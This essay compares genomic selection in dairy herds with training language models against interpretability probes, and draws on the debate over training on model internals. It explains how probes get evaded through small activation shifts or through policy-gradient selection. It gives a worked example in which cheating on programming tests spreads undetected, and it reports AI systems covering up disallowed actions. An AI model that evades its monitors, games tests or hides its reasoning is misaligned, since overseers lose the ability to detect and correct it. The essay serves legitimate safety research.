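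When markers are associated, each marker's frequency also changes with those of its neighbors, and the formula becomes Δp = (i/2σ)Vβ, where V is the matrix of covariances between marker readings. Wientjes and colleagues saw a similar pattern at the causal loci in their simulated livestock, where the change in a variant's frequency depended on its own effect but also, to a large extent, on its current frequency and the loci linked to it.

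Biologists have known the general result since the 1970s, when Russell Lande published an equation that Grimmer (2026) cites in *Direct From Darwin*, Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄. The change in a population's average traits equals a matrix of genetic variances multiplied by the gradient of log average fitness. Grimmer proves that several standard training algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent, become faithful simulations of evolution with the right kind of random drift added. The proof covers asexual populations, where offspring inherit genomes almost intact, so it does not apply directly to cattle. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) also derives selection as steepest ascent, and notes that it stops when the population has no variation left.

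An AI experiment also suggests that the choice between selection and gradients matters less than one might expect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's responses against a small one, either by picking the highest-scoring of n responses (best-of-n sampling, which is pure selection) or by reinforcement learning. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d measures how far the responses have moved from the original model's, the gold scores followed

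best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

with a and b fitted separately for each method. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning needed to move the responses further for the same effect. But when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score, the two methods looked much more alike.

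### What a network can change and a herd cannot

A breeder has to work with the variants the herd already carries, which recombination reshuffles, because new mutations add little. In the simulation by Wientjes and colleagues, each animal had an average of 0.6 new mutations that affected the trait, but about 80% of these disappeared by chance within a generation.

A training update can move any of a network's weights to a value that no earlier version had, and Goodfire's model had 12 billion weights. More weights do not necessarily make a model better at exploiting a flawed score, though. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, and the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting point.

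Breeding and AI training differ more in the number of rounds than in the number of candidates. Goodfire's 360 updates used nearly 12 million responses, while the American dairy evaluation holds DNA readings from 13 million animals. American dairy breeders would have completed fewer than eight rounds of genomic selection since 2007, even if a generation took only two and a half years. The longest breeding simulations described above ran for 50 rounds. Large AI training runs take thousands of steps, each starting from the result of the last.

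The most important difference is that a network's activations for the same text can change with every update, whereas a laboratory reads the letter T as T in every generation. In a herd, only the variants that tend to be inherited with T change. Goodfire removes this difference by taking the activations from a frozen copy of the network, so its method is closer to a herd than training on a model's live activations is.

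In a herd, selection on the score also doesn't favor T chromosomes that lack the favorable variant over those that carry it. Both have the same score at that marker, so selection favors them equally over C. Recombination slowly makes more T chromosomes without the variant, but selection would favor them over the others only if a second pressure acted on the variant itself.

### A favored variant that harms fertility

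Natural selection could supply that pressure. It continues in a managed herd because animals that conceive easily and survive leave more offspring than the breeder planned. The following example is an inference from standard population genetics, not a case breeders have reported.

In the earlier herd, half the chromosomes carry T. A variant that adds 100 kg of milk is on 80% of the T chromosomes and 20% of the C chromosomes. Suppose the variant also lowers fertility, so that chromosomes with it leave 10% fewer copies. The breeder selects on the marker using its original estimated effect of 60 kg, which gives T an advantage of about 20% per generation with the numbers above. The table leaves out further recombination.

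| Chromosome | Relative copies per generation | Start | 10 generations | 20 generations | 30 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T with the variant | 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 | 40% | 45% | 31% | 14% |
| T without it | 1.2 | 10% | 32% | 63% | 84% |
| C with the variant | 0.9 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| C without it | 1 | 40% | 21% | 7% | 1% |

Selection favors the chromosome that keeps the marker but has lost the variant. After 20 generations, the average prediction is 26 kg per chromosome higher than at the start, but milk yield is 19 kg per chromosome lower. The variant's frequency hardly changes in the first five generations, so early milk records would give little warning.

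In the sorting test, empty T chromosomes take over only when the breeder selects on the score. If the breeder chose parents at random, natural selection would still remove the variant, but empty T chromosomes would reach only 18% after 20 generations. If the breeder selected on true breeding values that varied as much as the scores, the variant would spread to about 97% of chromosomes even though it reduces fertility.

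Here the herd adapts against the predictor without an adversary in the usual sense. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where an agent's goals differ from the regulator's, and natural selection has no goals. But it has a similar effect, because it favors the chromosomes that the breeder's score overrates.

The process is slow unless the harm is large. Among T chromosomes, the ratio of those with the variant to those without it falls by 10% per generation, however hard the breeder selects on the marker. At that rate, it takes 13 generations for a ratio of four to one to fall to equal numbers. If the variant reduced fertility by only 1%, the same change would take about 138 generations. Retraining would also limit the damage. By generation 20, a model fitted to new milk records would put the effect of T at 30 kg instead of 60. The breeder could also limit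 the damage by recording fertility and including it in the selection index.

The elements of such a case do occur in livestock. In the American pigs described earlier, the genetic correlation between growth and a trait related to litter size became increasingly negative, so some variants that raise growth may well reduce reproduction. Harmful variants also spread through hitchhiking. In *Allele frequency changes due to hitch-hiking in genomic selection programs*, Liu, Sørensen and colleagues (2014) studied this process over 25 generations in simulated populations of 400 animals.

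But hitchhiking, in which linkage keeps a harmful variant next to a useful one, is almost the reverse of what the example requires. In the example, the chromosomes that spread are those where recombination has separated the marker from the variant. The simulation by Wientjes and colleagues couldn't have produced that result through fertility, because every mated pair had exactly ten offspring. A direct test would follow particular stretches of chromosome through a herd and check whether the copies that had lost the variant left more descendants.

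*Changes in allele frequencies and genetic architecture due to selection in two pig populations* reports that rates of genetic gain for most livestock traits have been stable for many generations, even under strong selection, though it warns that more accurate selection might change this. The stable gains indirectly suggest that empty markers are not spreading on a large scale, but breeders keep retraining their models, which would hide a slow spread.

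### Direct pressure on activations

A probe used in training can face far stronger pressure than a genetic marker does. The strength of that pressure depends on whether the training algorithm backpropagates through the probe.

Suppose a probe multiplies each activation h_k by a weight w_k and adds up the results. If training includes this score in the loss with strength λ, the gradient of the loss contains the term

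λ Σ_k w_k ∇h_k(y)

where ∇h_k(y) describes how activation k would respond to a change in each of the network's weights while the text y stays the same. The update therefore pushes the activations for that text directly against the probe.

Such a probe is easy to evade because small shifts in many activations add up to a large change in its score. Suppose it reads 4,000 activations and gives them all weights of size 1, some positive and some negative. If the activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of √4,000, or about 63. If training then shifts every activation by 0.05 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 200, more than three standard deviations, though no single activation looks unusual. Real activations are not independent, so the exact figure would differ. To do the same in a herd, a breeder would have to edit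 thousands of markers in every calf.

### Indirect pressure through the choice of text

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a policy gradient, which makes texts with high rewards more likely without differentiating through the probe. If π(y) is the probability that the model produces text y, and R(y) is its reward, the full gradient of the average reward is

∇E[R] = E[R ∇log π] + E[∇R]

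The first term changes how often the model produces each text. The second exists only if the reward for a given text depends on the weights, as it does when a probe reads the live model. Standard policy-gradient training treats the reward as a plain number and omits the second term, and having the probe read a frozen copy of the model makes that term zero. In both cases, the update does not directly target the activations that a given text produces, but they may still change as a side effect because the same weights produce both the text and the activations.

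What remains is close to selection. If a model could adjust the probability of each response separately, a simple version of the update would be

Δπ(y) = η π(y)[R(y) − R̄]

where R̄ is the average reward and η is the step size. A response spreads in proportion to its current share and its advantage over the average, much as a marker variant does in a herd.

Another invented example shows that this is enough to favor text that misleads the probe. A model can solve a programming task honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Honest attempts earn 0.5 points on average because half fail, and cheating always earns 1 point. A probe subtracts a point from every response it flags. At first it catches 95% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest attempts. Each update multiplies a response's share by e^(0.1R) and rescales the shares to total 100%.

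| Response | Reward | Start | 20 updates | 50 updates | 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, not flagged | 0.5 | 57% | 74% | 67% | 16% |
| Honest, flagged | −0.5 | 3% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Cheating, flagged | 0 | 38% | 18% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Cheating, not flagged | 1 | 2% | 7% | 29% | 84% |

Cheating falls from 40% to 25% over the first 20 updates, and a developer who stopped there would conclude that the penalty worked. After 100 updates, cheating has risen to 84% and the probe detects almost none of it. The probe and the activations for any given response haven't changed, and no response needs to be an attempt at deception. Undetected cheating spreads because it earns the most reward, just as the empty T chromosome spreads because it leaves the most copies.

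A larger penalty would not help in this example, since it applies only to flagged responses. Making honest attempts succeed more often would help. If they always succeeded, they would earn as much as undetected cheating, and the ratio between the two would stay at 57 to 2. The outcome also depends on some undetected cheating being present at the start, because a type of response that never occurs can't be reinforced.

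In a real network, learning from one response also changes the probability of similar ones, so a model may reach undetected cheating through intermediate steps that earn partial rewards. The same generalization can help the developer if a model that learns not to cheat in detectable ways also cheats less in other ways. The example therefore shows that indirect pressure can defeat a probe, but not how often it will.

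A second pressure isn't always necessary either. In the arithmetic experiment by the two Stanford students, the probe's score was the only reward. The orderly style the probe favored was presumably easier to learn than correct arithmetic.

None of this requires the model to know about the probe, though adversarial Goodhart in the strict sense may. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and warned that their formulas might break down once models were. Their language models belonged to the GPT-3 series, so this reassurance is out of date. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attempted to cover up disallowed actions. If a model could work out how a probe affects its reward, it would search for evasive responses itself, in addition to the search that training already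 performs.

### The case for leaving internal signals out of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule and called breaking it "the Most Forbidden Technique". He said developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on a tool that reads the method, because they need the tool to find out when the model is misbehaving.

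The argument is strongest where developers have no other way to check. They can easily catch a wrong sum, but a model that hides its intentions may give the same answers as an honest one. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker check. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As written reasoning reveals less, developers lose more if a tool that reads activations stops working.

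Dairy breeders can risk selecting hard on a predictor because they can check it against the daughters' milk records a few years later, and selecting on the predictor doesn't prevent anyone from weighing milk. A developer who trains against a deception probe may never get a comparable check on whether the model is deceptive.

But the breeding experiments show a limit of Mowshowitz's rule. In the simulated maize, the predictor lost accuracy about as fast when breeders ignored it and selected on true values as when they selected on its predictions. If a probe is kept out of training, the model isn't rewarded for evading it, but training on outputs alone can still make the probe out of date.

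### Loops that do not close

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models, but he thinks human brains use a version of the forbidden technique. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so some innate reward must respond to activity inside a learned model of the world.

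His explanation is that brains store beliefs and desires separately and update them in different ways. The reward is computed from the beliefs but trains only the desires. Beliefs change when predictions fail, so the reward can't directly make the belief that a friend is suffering harder to detect.

Byrnes qualified this in a footnote of February 13, 2026. Suppose the system's beliefs already contain two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers an alarm. The reward won't create the other plan, but will reinforce it if the system happens to try it. The system might also approach that plan gradually, through intermediate plans that earn some reward. Byrnes doesn't consider the human version very robust either, because people learn to turn their attention away from whatever triggers an unpleasant reaction while still understanding the situation.

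Breeding a herd is an open loop of this kind. The score affects which animals breed, but not how their DNA encodes milk yield. Genomic selection is therefore a long-running example of what happens when a reward can only choose among existing variants. The results fit both the post and its footnote. Predictors lose accuracy over generations rather than all at once, but selection still spreads variants that score well without improving the trait.

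Language models have no known division between beliefs and desires. One commenter suggested gradient routing, a method that restricts which weights a given training signal can change, so that a probe's reward would change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter added that such weights may not exist, and that creating them might reduce performance.

Another proposal limits how often the pressure acts. The forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* describes a robot that monitors the amygdala, a brain region associated with anger, and repeatedly removes the half of humanity with the highest readings. Evolution would eventually move anger to a region the robot doesn't read. If the robot acted only once, the survivors really would be less angry. The post concludes that developers could train on internal signals as a final step, if they did no capability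 training during or after that step and ran their evaluations on the version from before it.

The thought experiment assumes that anger helps people survive or reproduce. Without that benefit, no selection pressure would restore it. Similarly, nothing favors animals that carry a marker without the variant over animals that carry both, unless the variant does harm. The proposal also treats a training run as one round of selection, although each update is a separate round.

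### The case for finding out

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that nobody yet knows enough to forbid training on model internals. He argues that all training optimizes some imperfect proxy for good behavior, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept outputs as targets but reject activations. He suggests activations may even be better for some purposes, such as checking whether a model behaved well only because it had detected a test.

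Nanda distinguishes between putting a probe's score into the loss, which gives training strong information about how to break the probe, and using it as a reward. He also argues that training tends to take the easiest route. A probe has to withstand every evasion training can find if the task rewards only bad behavior, but if a good alternative exists, the probe only has to make evasion less attractive than that alternative. The programming example fits this argument, because undetected cheating takes over when honest work earns half as much as cheating but gains nothing when honest work earns the same.

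He is more worried about refitting the probe regularly during training. Refitting would probably make the method work better, but it would also put pressure on the model's readability in general, so its activations might become unreadable to any simple probe. If the probe stays frozen, he expects that researchers could usually fit a new one after training.

Breeders would find this surprising, because retraining is their main remedy for a failing predictor. Gao and colleagues also calculated that replacing an outdated reward model with a fresh one k times should raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k, if the constants in their formula stayed the same. They said these replacements would not reduce the regressional part of the error.

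The two views are compatible, because re-estimating marker effects cannot make DNA unreadable. In Jannink's barley simulation, however, repeated selection on retrained scores fixed the markers closest to the causal loci and so used up the variation that was easiest to read, which partly parallels Nanda's worry. The early AI evidence is more encouraging, since in at least one experiment refitted probes still detected the harmful signal after training.

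Several commenters objected that the issue is whether training has left any detector untouched. One feared that companies would adopt any technique that appeared to work unless someone had already shown that it hid the problem. Another expected a probe used as a reward to do wider damage than a probe in the loss, because differentiating through one probe mostly breaks that probe, while a reward may teach the model to avoid whatever probes in general detect. Nanda replied that experiments should settle such questions. Evidence from breeding can't settle this one, because breeding never puts direct pressure on a herd's marker readings.

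Nanda also doubted that interpretability was reliable enough to serve as the final check that critics wanted to protect. In February 2026, he called its use in companies' published safety assessments experimental. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Using a tool this unreliable as a training target is risky, because the model has many errors to exploit. The tool's results are also weak evidence that training on some other signal did no harm.

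### Keeping an independent measure in reserve

Some researchers favor a compromise in which developers may train on an internal signal as long as they keep other measures out of training and use them to check the result. Any type of measure could then be used in training. The value of the check depends on how different the reserved measures are from the one used in training, since two probes may miss the same things, or may both lose accuracy when training targets only one of them.

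A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let two predictors be M₁ = G + X₁ and M₂ = G + X₂, where the goal G and both errors have mean zero and variance 1, and the errors are independent of the goal. A candidate chosen because M₁ = 2 has an expected G of 1 and an expected error X₁ of 1. If the errors have a correlation of r, the expected value of the reserved measure is

E(M₂ | M₁ = 2) = 1 + r

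If the errors are unrelated, M₂ averages 1, which makes the overestimate visible, but most of it is hidden at a correlation of 0.8, where M₂ averages 1.8. The formula covers only regressional error. If training adapts to M₁ over many rounds, the errors may become more correlated than when the developer measured them.

In the French study of elite dairy cows, udder health was a held-out measure because special treatment was unlikely to inflate it. A second milk record from the same farm would have had the same error as the first.

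Goodfire's final evaluation was less independent, because Gemini produced both its grades and the labels for its probes. A probe fitted at another layer on the same labels could also reproduce the labels' mistakes. An independent check needs to get its answers from a different source, such as the small program that marked the students' arithmetic, but nobody yet has an equally dependable source for deception.
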